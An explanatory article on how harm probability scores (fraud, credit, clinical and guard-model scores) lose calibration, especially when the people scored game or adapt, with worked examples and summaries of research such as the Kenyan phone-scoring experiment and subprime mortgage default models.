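# Calibration drift in harm probability scores when the people scored adapt

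## What does it mean for a harm score to be calibrated, and to drift?

A harm score is a number between 0 and 1 that an organisation treats as the probability of harm, such as a payment being fraudulent, a post breaking a platform's rules, or a request to a chatbot being dangerous. The score is calibrated when it matches the actual rate of harm, so that about 3 in 100 payments with a score of 0.03 turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration drift is a change in how the score relates to the actual rate after deployment. The fraud rate among payments scored 0.03 might become 2% or 6%, and decisions based on the score then go wrong without any visible fault in the software.

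Most causes of drift are impersonal, but one is how people respond to being scored. The people behind the payments, posts and requests often know or guess that they are being scored, and some change their behaviour to get a better result. The literature calls these people strategic agents. The scorer is the organisation that deploys the score and acts on it.

A card issuer's fraud score is the plainest case. A classifier, a program that has learned from past payments with known outcomes, takes in the amount, the device and the merchant and returns a number such as 0.03. In content moderation, the Perspective service does something similar for the toxicity of online comments. Around language models the usual tool is a guard model, a second model that reads the user's request or the chatbot's reply and labels it "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based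 Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe where its probability comes from. The guard model computes a raw value, or logit, for each of the two words, and the harm score is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

That formula gives a p between 0 and 1, but it doesn't guarantee that p matches the actual rate of harm, which has to be checked by measurement. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their tests on the ground that the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

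### Measuring calibration

Write S for the score and Y = 1 for an item that proves harmful. The score is calibrated if, for every value s,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = s$$

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces it to weather forecasting and reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by the probability given. Of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain in the forties, 8 were followed by rain, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low. No single forecast could have shown this, just as one fraudulent payment with a score of 0.03 is no evidence against the score. The outcomes of a few thousand payments with that score might be.

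Plotting the observed rate of harm against the score gives the calibration curve. For a calibrated score it is the diagonal. Two numbers describe the commonest departures from it, and both come from fitting the line

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(s), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Statisticians usually estimate the intercept α with β held at 1. A negative α means that the scores are too high on average, and a positive α means that they are too low. The slope β concerns the spread of the scores, and a slope under 1 means that they are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that assigns nearly 100% to a group in which 75% have the event and nearly 0% to a group in which 25% do.

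In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) used data from 894 women to test a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The calibration slope was 0.93, close to the ideal of 1, but the intercept was 0.81 rather than the ideal of 0. An intercept of 0.81 means the actual odds of malignancy were 2.25 times the predicted odds, so women with a score of 10% had a risk of roughly 20%.

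Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the whole curve into one figure. The analyst sorts n items into M bands by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the observed rate of harm in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed rate}(B_m) - \text{mean score}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. It also has no sign, so an ECE of 5% could mean the scores are too high, too low, or some of each.

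Much of the machine-learning literature computes a different quantity under the same name. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compares a model's confidence in whichever class it predicts with how often that prediction is right, and Liu and colleagues do the same for guard models. Silva Filho and colleagues, writing about problems with many classes, warn that this is a much weaker notion and that later authors have not always noticed. It can also mislead with two classes. Suppose a guard model gives half its items a harm score of 0.9, and 80% of them are harmful. It gives the other half 0.1, and none are harmful. The model is 90% confident in every prediction, since a score of 0.1 means 90% confidence that the item is harmless, and it is right 90% of the time overall. The confidence version of ECE pools the two halves and is therefore zero, even though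 both harm scores are off by ten percentage points.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and only the true probabilities achieve the lowest expected value. ECE lacks that property. A scorer who gave every payment the base rate (the overall share of fraud) would have an ECE of zero, but the scores would be useless for telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

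### Ranking well and still being wrong

The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank harmful items above harmless ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. An invented set of 10,000 payments shows how well a score can do on one while doing badly on the other.

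| Score | Payments | Frauds the score implies | Actual frauds | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 1,900 | 38 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% | 100 | 4 | 100 | 100% |

Every fraudulent payment scores higher than every honest one, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the top band has a score of 4%, and every payment in it is fraudulent. The ECE is only 1.7%, because the band with this 96-point error contains just 1% of payments. The Brier score is 0.0093, hardly better than the 0.0099 from giving every payment a score of 1%.

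Milder versions occur in practice. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUROC near 0.90 at a new site, while its calibration slope fell to 0.304 and only 61 events occurred for every 100 predicted.

### Why the number itself matters

If a scorer only ever reviewed the hundred worst payments of the day, ranking would be enough. Most scorers act on a cut-off, and there the probability carries the decision. Suppose that a missed fraud costs 100, that a wrongly blocked customer costs 5, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Letting through a payment with fraud probability p then costs 100p on average, and blocking it costs 5(1 − p). Blocking is the cheaper choice when

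$$100p > 5(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{5}{105} \approx 4.8\%$$

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Because the formula doesn't depend on the model, a scorer can set the threshold from business costs and keep it when the model is replaced. *Decoupling Decision-Making in Fraud Prevention through Classifier Calibration for Business Logic Action* (Luzio, Ponti and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach, based on work at Mercado Libre, the Latin American online marketplace.

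All this assumes that p is right. If a band of payments has a score of 3% but a true fraud rate of 6%, the rule lets them through at an average cost of 6 each, when blocking them would have cost 4.70. Over 10,000 such payments, the scorer loses an extra 13,000. The result is worse for the payments in the table, where a score with perfect ranking stops no fraud at a cut-off of 4.8%. The scorer could search past data for a cut-off that works (anything between 2% and 4% for the payments in the table), but would have to repeat the search whenever costs or base rates changed.

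Overestimating risk wastes effort. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

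### Recalibration and retraining

When the calibration curve is off the diagonal, recalibration can often correct it without changing the model. It refits only the map from raw score to probability, using items with known outcomes that the model did not train on.

Platt scaling passes the model's raw output z through a logistic curve, $q = \sigma(az + b)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and picks the a and b that make the observed outcomes most likely. The parameter b shifts all the scores up or down, and a stretches or squeezes them. When z is a logit, the method therefore corrects the faults that the calibration intercept and slope measure, and little else.

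Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower risk. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, so it can follow a rising curve of any shape. However, it needs more data to do so reliably, and it gives the same probability to every item on a step.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single parameter, T, before converting it to a probability. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away. No score can cross 50%, and the method cannot shift the general level of the scores independently of their spread, so it is poorly suited to cases where the only change is that a rare harm has become more common.

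Which recalibration method works best depends on how the scores are wrong. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best on image classifiers, which were mainly overconfident. On one standard image set, it cut a large network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) studied tree-based models that predict which telephone customers will leave, whose developers had given the rarer class extra weight. Isotonic regression worked best on four of the five models, and temperature scaling failed. Fraud data look more like this second case because positives are rare. All these results assume that the items used for fitting resemble the items scored later, an assumption that drift can break.

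Retraining refits the model on newer data, so it can change how items rank. Platt and temperature scaling keep the ranking the same, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. Recalibration needs less data than retraining because it estimates one or two numbers, or one curve, instead of a whole model. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, full refits never performed better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it. But recalibration can't correct for changes in the relative importance of the inputs. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes "level drift", which a new baseline risk corrects, from "structural drift", which requires a new model.

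### What makes calibration drift

The simplest cause of drift is a change in the base rate, and even a modest change can be enough. In the bank-account fraud data that Luzio and colleagues used, the monthly share of fraudulent applications ranged from 0.85% to 1.5%. Suppose a score is calibrated in a month when the share is 0.85%, and the share then rises to 1.5% while fraudulent and honest applications each keep the same mix of features. The odds of fraud at every score are now 1.78 times as high, so a score of 3% corresponds to a risk of 5.2%, which is above the 4.8% threshold.

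The inputs can also change while the risk attached to any given input stays the same. A perfect model would stay calibrated, but a real one is more accurate for some kinds of customer than for others, and new customers may be of a kind it scores inaccurately. Faulty measurement can also change the inputs. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that missing inputs, late data and altered data fields were more consistently associated with worsening calibration than changes in the patients were.

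A third cause is a change in the link between inputs and harm, so that the same facts indicate a different risk. For example, a new security check can make stolen card details less useful, or a treatment can improve. The scorer may also change the model, which changes the meaning of every score that staff and software already act on.

Strategic agents may game the score by changing what the scorer sees without changing the true risk, which puts harmful items in low-scoring bands. They may also improve, which means changing the risk itself. One variant of the bank-account data imitates gaming by letting the features shift over time, as if fraudsters were learning to evade detection. The dataset's creators built in this shift rather than observing it.

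Acting on a score can move the calibration curve even if nobody responds strategically. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out that when doctors successfully treat the patients a model marks as high-risk, fewer of those patients have the event. The model then appears to overpredict their risk.

### Where the term comes from

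The phrase "calibration drift" came into use in clinical prediction. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) used it in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* for models of death after heart operations. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) put it in a title, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. In 2021, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues still wrote of "the so-called calibration drift" in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, citing Davis.

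Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, then tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. Discrimination stayed stable, with an AUROC around 0.75, but calibration worsened as all seven models increasingly overpredicted risk, the regression models most of all. The incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, and Davis and colleagues link the growing overprediction mainly to changes in that rate. Differences between the models matched changes in how strongly particular inputs predicted injury.

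Van Calster and colleagues report a starker example from heart surgery. In 2001, the EuroSCORE model predicted an average risk of death of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. A decade later, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout.

Patients played almost no strategic part in this. Someone on a ward gains nothing from a lower predicted risk of kidney injury and could not easily fake the blood tests behind the prediction. Surgeons may have played a larger part. Hospitals also use such models to compare units while allowing for how ill their patients were, so a surgeon judged against the predicted death rate has some reason to record every risk factor. Fuller recording would raise predictions, and EuroSCORE's predictions did rise. This explanation is conjecture. The published one is that patients were older and sicker and surgeons were more willing to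 operate on them, and we cannot separate the two explanations using the averages alone.

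## How does an adapting agent break a calibrated score?

A surgeon who starts recording every risk factor changes the model's inputs but leaves the patient as ill as before. The standard mathematical treatment of such behaviour, strategic classification, is a game with two moves, set out in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The scorer publishes a rule. Each agent then decides whether to change its features, the facts the rule takes as input, and the scorer receives only the changed version.

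"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of school admissions. Children from homes with many books do better at school, so the number of books at home is a useful predictor until a school selects pupils by it. Parents can then fill an attic with unread books, and the number stops being a useful predictor because the extra books don't make their children any better at school.

### What an agent gains by moving

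Write x for the agent's original features, x′ for the changed ones and c(x, x′) for the cost of the change. The decision f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The agent picks the x′ that maximises

$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

Being accepted instead of rejected raises an agent's utility by 2, so a rejected agent moves only if moving to an accepted x′ subtracts less than 2. It chooses the accepted x′ that subtracts the least. All other agents stay where they are.

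Hardt and colleagues ran an experiment on 7,076 reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer loses almost nothing by adding words but loses revenue by removing a link, since the link is often the point of the message. They then simulated spammers who changed their reviews accordingly. A classifier designed to anticipate these changes beat a standard one even when spammers could change only a little.

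Many scorers do more than accept or reject. They use the score to set a credit limit or to order a review queue, so every small change in the score is worth something to the agent. The simplest version makes the benefit equal to the score itself. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, solve it for a linear score θ·x, where θ lists the weight of each feature, and a cost that grows with the square of the distance moved. An agent who wants a high score maximises

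$$\theta \cdot x' - c\,\|x' - x\|^2$$

where c is now a single number, the price of movement. At the best x′, a further small step would add as much cost as benefit, so the gradient is zero:

$$\theta - 2c\,(x' - x) = 0, \quad\text{which gives}\quad x' = x + \frac{\theta}{2c}$$

Halving c doubles the movement. The agent also changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the inputs the model relies on most shift the most.

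An agent wants a lower harm score, so the sign flips and the agent moves from x to x − θ/(2c). This lowers the score θ·x by ‖θ‖²/(2c). Suppose θ·x is the logit of a calibrated harm score and ‖θ‖² is 2. If c is 1, every agent lowers its logit by 1, and an item with a true risk of 50% gets a score of 27%. If c is 0.5, the logit falls by 2 and the same item gets 12%.

That error is large but easy to fix. Everyone faces the same cost, so every logit falls by the same amount. The ranking doesn't change, the calibration slope stays at 1, and (with c at 1) the intercept rises from 0 to 1. The scorer can recalibrate by adding 1 to every logit. In this model, the correction wouldn't cause agents to move again, because they respond to θ, and adding a constant doesn't change θ. The error is harder to correct when only some agents move.

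### Why the curve flattens

Harmful agents often have the most reason to adapt. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) model spam filtering and assume that spammers alter their messages but legitimate senders don't. They assume this partly because a filter that is accurate only if honest people also rewrite their emails would be a bad filter.

Take a calibrated score with two bands. The 0.2 band holds 1,000 items, of which 200 are harmful, and the 0.8 band holds 250, of which 200 are harmful. The people behind 100 of the harmful items in the upper band then learn how to score 0.2, and their items stay just as harmful. The true rates become

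$$\frac{200 + 100}{1000 + 100} = 27.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{200 - 100}{250 - 100} = 66.7\%$$

The mean score falls from 32% to 27.2%, while the true base rate stays at 32%. The ECE rises from 0 to 8%, and the calibration slope drops from 1 to 0.60. If the scorer blocks the upper band, the number of harmful items that get through rises from 200 to 300. A third of the items it blocks are now harmless, up from a fifth.

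The curve flattens because the lower band has taken in items riskier than those already there, and the upper band has lost some of its riskiest. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, prove a general version of this for features that have no effect on the outcome. After agents move, the harm rate at any point is an average of the old rates at the points they came from, weighted by how many came from each. An average can't fall outside the range of the rates that go into it, so mixing pulls the curve towards the middle. Collecting more data doesn't reverse this, because items with different risks now have identical features.

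How much the curve flattens depends on how far the harmful agents move relative to the original spread of scores. Suppose that the logits of harmful items and of harmless items each follow a bell curve with variance v. If the score is calibrated, the centres of the two curves must lie exactly v apart. Now let every harmful agent lower its logit by δ while the harmless ones stay where they are. The calibration slope becomes

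$$\beta = 1 - \frac{\delta}{v}$$

When v = 4 and δ = 1, the slope falls to 0.75 and the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.86. If δ equals v, the slope is zero and the score carries no information about harm.

Adaptation can also make the curve steeper than before, because honest customers have reason to avoid failed payments too. If 25 of the 50 harmless items in the upper band had moved down instead, the true rates would be 19.5% in the lower band and 88.9% in the upper.

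### Gaming, improvement, entry and exit

So far every agent has been gaming: the score changed and the risk didn't. Hardt and colleagues build this into their model, since they judge accuracy against the agent's original features. Agents may also improve, and Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal test for telling the two apart. Let Y be a good outcome, such as an applicant's skill. The improvement that a rule f induces is

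$$I(f) = E[\,Y \text{ after agents adapt to } f\,] - E[\,Y\,]$$

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. For a harm score, the sign reverses. The test uses the population average, so a rule passes even if most agents fake their features, provided enough others really change.

Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to get the job are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute. An observer can't tell which they are doing from their behaviour.

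Agents may also respond by leaving or arriving. A fraud ring whose payments keep failing may try another bank, and new rings may arrive if they hear that a bank's checks are weak. The table shows each response in the two-band example.

| Response | True rate, 0.2 band | True rate, 0.8 band | Mean score | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 32% | 32% |
| Gaming by 100 harmful items from the upper band | 27.3% | 66.7% | 27.2% | 32% |
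| Gaming by half the upper band, harmful and harmless alike | 26.7% | 80% | 26% | 32% |
| Improvement by half the upper band, down to the lower band's risk | 20% | 80% | 26% | 26% |
| Exit of 100 harmful items from the upper band | 20% | 66.7% | 27.8% | 26.1% |
| Entry of 100 harmful items into the lower band | 27.3% | 80% | 31.1% | 37% |

When half the upper band moves down, the mean score falls to 26% whether the agents are gaming or improving. A scorer who watches only the scores therefore has to wait for outcomes to learn whether risk has fallen too.

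Even when outcomes are known, the scorer can't tell from band totals whether the old fraudsters adapted or new ones replaced them. If 100 harmful items leave the upper band and 100 unrelated harmful items arrive in the lower band, every figure matches the row for gaming by harmful items. Telling the two cases apart requires records that follow the same account, card or device over time, which is one reason field evidence of gaming is hard to get.

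People can also start behaving better in ways the model doesn't measure. If 50 harmful items in the upper band became harmless this way, their scores would stay at 0.8 while the band's true rate of harm fell to 60%, so the scores would overstate the risk.

### Features that cause the outcome

Some features are safer than others for a scorer to rely on. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a loan. A borrower's income may affect whether they repay, so an applicant who finds a better-paid job becomes a better risk, and the lender is right to lower their risk score. Education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background, in which case an applicant who acquires a certificate just to please the lender is no more likely to repay than before.

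Their main result for uncertain outcomes concerns cross-entropy, a loss equal to −ln of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. They split the loss after adaptation into three parts: randomness that no model could predict, loss due to information that the model's features lack, and what they call transfer error, which arises when the probabilities that fitted best before adaptation no longer fit best afterwards.

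The best-fitting model that uses only causal features has zero transfer error and a bounded total loss. If a model also uses correlated features, its loss is unbounded, because agents can break the correlation and the model may then give a tiny probability to a very common outcome.

Horowitz and Rosenfeld had already proved that if a model uses only causal features, adaptation changes the number of agents at each feature value but not the harm rate at that value. This result matters most for calibration. In the improvement row of the table, for example, people moved from one band to another and both bands kept their harm rates.

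The proof relies on the strong assumption that the unobserved causes of the outcome are unrelated to the causal features. Suppose that people on low incomes also tend to have insecure jobs, which the lender can't see. Those who raise their income to a given level will still tend to have insecure jobs, so they will default more often than people who were already at that level. Agents may also move to feature values that were rare in the past, where the model is likely to be less accurate.

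Dropping correlated features also loses information, because those features help with prediction as long as people don't change them. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best classifier kept using the correlated feature when agents could make only small changes. The feature's weight shrank as agents became able to make larger changes, and eventually reached zero.

A fraud score restricted to causal features would have very little information to use. The device, the time of day and the merchant are clues to who is paying, but none of them makes a payment fraudulent. The restriction suits credit scores better, since income and existing debt plausibly affect repayment. In moderation, the text of a post is often itself the harm, so an author who removes a threat has improved, while one who misspells it has gamed the score.

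A rule based on a non-causal feature can still encourage improvement. An exam result doesn't cause knowledge, but if studying is the easiest way to raise the result, people will study. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this in which X raises the outcome Y, Y raises an indicator Z, and the rule rewards only Z. Agents improve Y whenever changing X and Z together is easier than changing Z alone.

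Calibration can suffer even when people improve. With one set of costs that fits the conditions, agents raise Z by 1.25 and Y by 0.5. In the original data, a difference of 1.25 in Z went with an average difference of 0.83 in Y, so predictions of Y from Z become 0.33 too high.

Treating every response as gaming can also make a classifier less accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld took a card-fraud dataset, simulated how agents would respond, and used a fitted model to determine how outcomes would change. A classifier that anticipated agents' responses but assumed fixed outcomes reached 78.4% accuracy, against 86.6% for one that also allowed outcomes to change. On a spam dataset, the fixed-outcome method had a predicted accuracy of 91.2% but an actual accuracy of 84%. The researchers had deliberately included a feature in that test that helped up to a point and did harm beyond it, so the gap shows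 that assuming fixed outcomes can lead to a large error, but not how large the error usually is.

### How real agents differ from the model

Work on strategic classification usually makes strong assumptions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) lists them: the scorer discloses the rule, every agent wants the same decision, and all agents respond rationally and face the same cost, which the scorer knows.

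Equal costs matter a good deal for calibration because they made the drift in the linear example a uniform shift. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, object to assuming equal costs because some people can manipulate their features more easily than others. Dong and colleagues let the cost vary from agent to agent. They also hide the costs and the original features from the scorer, who must learn from the altered features and the outcomes. This setup is much closer to the position of a bank or a platform.

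If agents are fully informed and perfectly rational, then under a cut-off rule every agent within reach of acceptance moves just far enough to get it, and agents slightly further away do nothing. Harm scores should therefore pile up immediately below the cut-off, with an empty stretch above it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt pointed out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that these assumptions produce jumps in the population's response that often don't appear in practice.

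People make mistakes even when they know the rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) describes an experiment in which 100 people advised a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation between the parts of a college application. Participants were shown how much each part counted. When there were two parts of similar weight, 21 of 27 participants found a best answer, but only 1 of 24 did when there were four parts of unequal weight. The best answer in the four-part case was to spend eight hours on the most important part, and participants gave it about four hours less than that on average.

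The study's participants had one attempt, a few minutes and no stake in the result, so the study is better evidence about a first-time loan applicant than about a fraud ring that can test thousands of payments and keep what works. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a scorer can do worse against confused agents than against rational ones, for instance when many qualified agents misjudge the rule and stop short of the threshold.

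*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rational agent with one taken from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. These agents feel losses more strongly than gains, judge their prospects against a rough personal reference point, and give too much weight to small chances. A scorer who expects rational agents can therefore misjudge how much people will adapt. Some agents give up on changes that would have benefited them, so the scorer rejects sound applicants to stop gaming that never happens. Others change more than a rational agent would and get past a defence built for smaller changes.

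Across six datasets, classifiers trained to expect rational agents lost between 5 and 8 percentage points of accuracy when the simulated agents were not rational. On the credit data, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.5%, while a classifier trained on the prospect-theory agent reached 82.4%. The test favours the new method because the simulated agents have the same kinds of bias it assumes. The test also measures only accuracy, not calibration.

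The linear example illustrates how such biases could affect calibration. Lv and colleagues set the weight on losses at 2.25 and count the effort of changing features as a loss. Multiplying that effort by 2.25 cuts the fall in each logit from 1 to 0.44. A scorer who had added 1 to every logit in advance, expecting rational agents, would then overstate the risk, giving an item with a true risk of 50% a score of 64%.

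## Do people really adapt to scores, and how is that told apart from ordinary drift?

People do change their behaviour when they know how a score works and benefit from a better one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, paid people in Kenya according to scores computed from their phone use, and chose each person's scoring rule at random. Outside such experiments, the evidence is harder to interpret because a recession, a new product or a different set of customers can also make scores miscalibrated.

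### Paying people to beat a score

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including the number of calls and the battery level. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use similar data to decide on loans. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan at the time. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers made weekly payments instead.

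In some weeks everyone got a flat amount, which gave a baseline. In other weeks, the rule paid participants for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Participants did more of what the rule rewarded, but the size of the response varied widely by behaviour. An extra cent per text sent produced about 24.5 more texts a week, 49 times the effect of an extra cent per person called during working hours. The text figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 16, but a joint test across behaviours rejects the hypothesis that nobody responded (p < 0.001).

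These responses show how hard each behaviour is to fake. Sending more texts is easier than making more calls, which is easier than getting other people to call. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found gaming twice as easy as someone at the 10th, so adding a constant to every score wouldn't fully correct for it.

The last stage tested complete scores. A typical message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. The standard rule was the linear formula that best predicted the target from unrewarded behaviour. The manipulation-aware rule minimised the error expected after people had responded:

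$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; E\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta\cdot(x+C^{-1}\beta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here y is the payment the person should get given their true income, x is their ordinary behaviour, β holds the weights and C holds the costs of faking each behaviour. The term C⁻¹β is the predicted change in behaviour, which an ordinary regression leaves out. Both methods included a penalty that limited the rules to three behaviours.

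For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. At an estimated cost of 0.035, a typical participant should respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week. Participants who saw the rule sent 17.5 fewer, with a standard error of 11. The manipulation-aware rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

Some participants saw the formula and a calculator that showed what each change would earn, while others knew only the target. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over income and the other targets.

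| Rule | Baseline behaviour | Secret rule | Disclosed rule, forecast | Disclosed rule, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.66 | $3.78 | $7.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.02 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the manipulation-aware rule instead would have limited the rise to 9.3%. With both rules disclosed, the manipulation-aware one had 11% less error (p = 0.021). For income alone, the reduction was 5% and could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Several of the other targets were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts sent in the first week, so the average reduction may be larger than a lender should expect. The standard rule also performed much better than forecast, which suggests that participants gamed it less effectively than the cost estimates implied.

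Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well. Among participants who knew only the target, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the unrewarded direction, while among those who saw the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction. But participants had only a week and little chance to experiment. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a swindler who spent several months testing a lender's approval rule with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

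Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the experiment is a clear case of gaming. It is weaker evidence about the size of calibration drift, because the researchers measured errors in small payments rather than a calibration curve, and phone use explained under 3% of the variation in income even before anyone had a reason to fake it.

### Poverty scores and borrowed credit histories

Governments that can't observe income often decide who gets aid by scoring households on their possessions and living conditions. In Colombia, where a low score qualifies a household for social programmes, Camacho and Conover (2011) found households bunching just below the cut-off. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, reports that the manipulation followed the disclosure of the rule to local officials and was worth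 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families hiding assets and of "borrowing and lending children".

The same 2020 paper cites an Indonesian study by Banerjee and colleagues. In that study, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, although hiding a television does not make a household poorer.

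Some borrowers adapt to credit scores by "piggybacking", which means paying to be added to a stranger's well-kept credit card account. The account's good history then appears on the borrower's file, though the borrower did nothing to earn it. By one estimate, a single such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers up a segment, for example from subprime to near-prime.

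That estimate concerns what an account does to a score. The damage to calibration also depends on how many people buy one, so a trick that works very well for its users can barely change the calibration curve if few people use it. Suppose there are 10,000 subprime borrowers with a default rate of 25% and 10,000 near-prime borrowers with a rate of 10%. If 2% of the subprime group buy an account and 28% of the buyers move up, 56 people join the near-prime group and its default rate rises to 10.1%. If the whole subprime group buys, 2,800 people move and the rate rises to 13.3%. Both figures assume that those who move still default at 25%, and ignore near-prime borrowers who move up themselves.

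### When lenders adapt instead of borrowers

Sometimes someone other than the person scored adapts. In the American subprime mortgage market, the share of new loans that lenders sold to investors, a practice known as securitisation, rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this change undermined the models that investors and rating agencies used to predict default.

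Those models relied on facts that a lender can document, such as the borrower's credit score (FICO) and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer can also learn things that are hard to prove to an outsider, such as that the applicant is likely to lose their job. A lender has good reason to find this out if it keeps the loan, but much less if it sells the loan, because investors won't pay for information they can't verify. In the 2015 journal version, Rajan and colleagues go further and say that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even when unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower.

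Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 10 of them would default. A careful loan officer questions them and turns down 20, including 6 of the 10 who would default. The default rate among the remaining 80 is 5%. If the officer stops asking questions and approves everyone, the rate doubles to 10%, though no borrower has changed and no file contains a false entry.

Rajan and colleagues looked for this effect by fitting a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and using it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. For 2006 loans, the gap was 25.5 points. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, for whom a loan officer's private knowledge should matter most. From 2003, the errors were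 also larger for loans with little documentation of income or assets.

As a check, the researchers predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation. The average error was close to zero. They also found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped using other information. The spread of interest rates at a given credit score narrowed, whereas it should have widened if cheaper funding had instead led lenders to accept riskier borrowers.

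Borrowers could also have inflated their credit scores. Rajan and colleagues reasoned that an inflated score should drop soon after the loan, and that such drops should be most common among low-scoring borrowers, where the model performed worst. The drops were more common among high-scoring borrowers. The check covered only drops within a year, so it would have missed a piggybacked account that stayed on the file longer.

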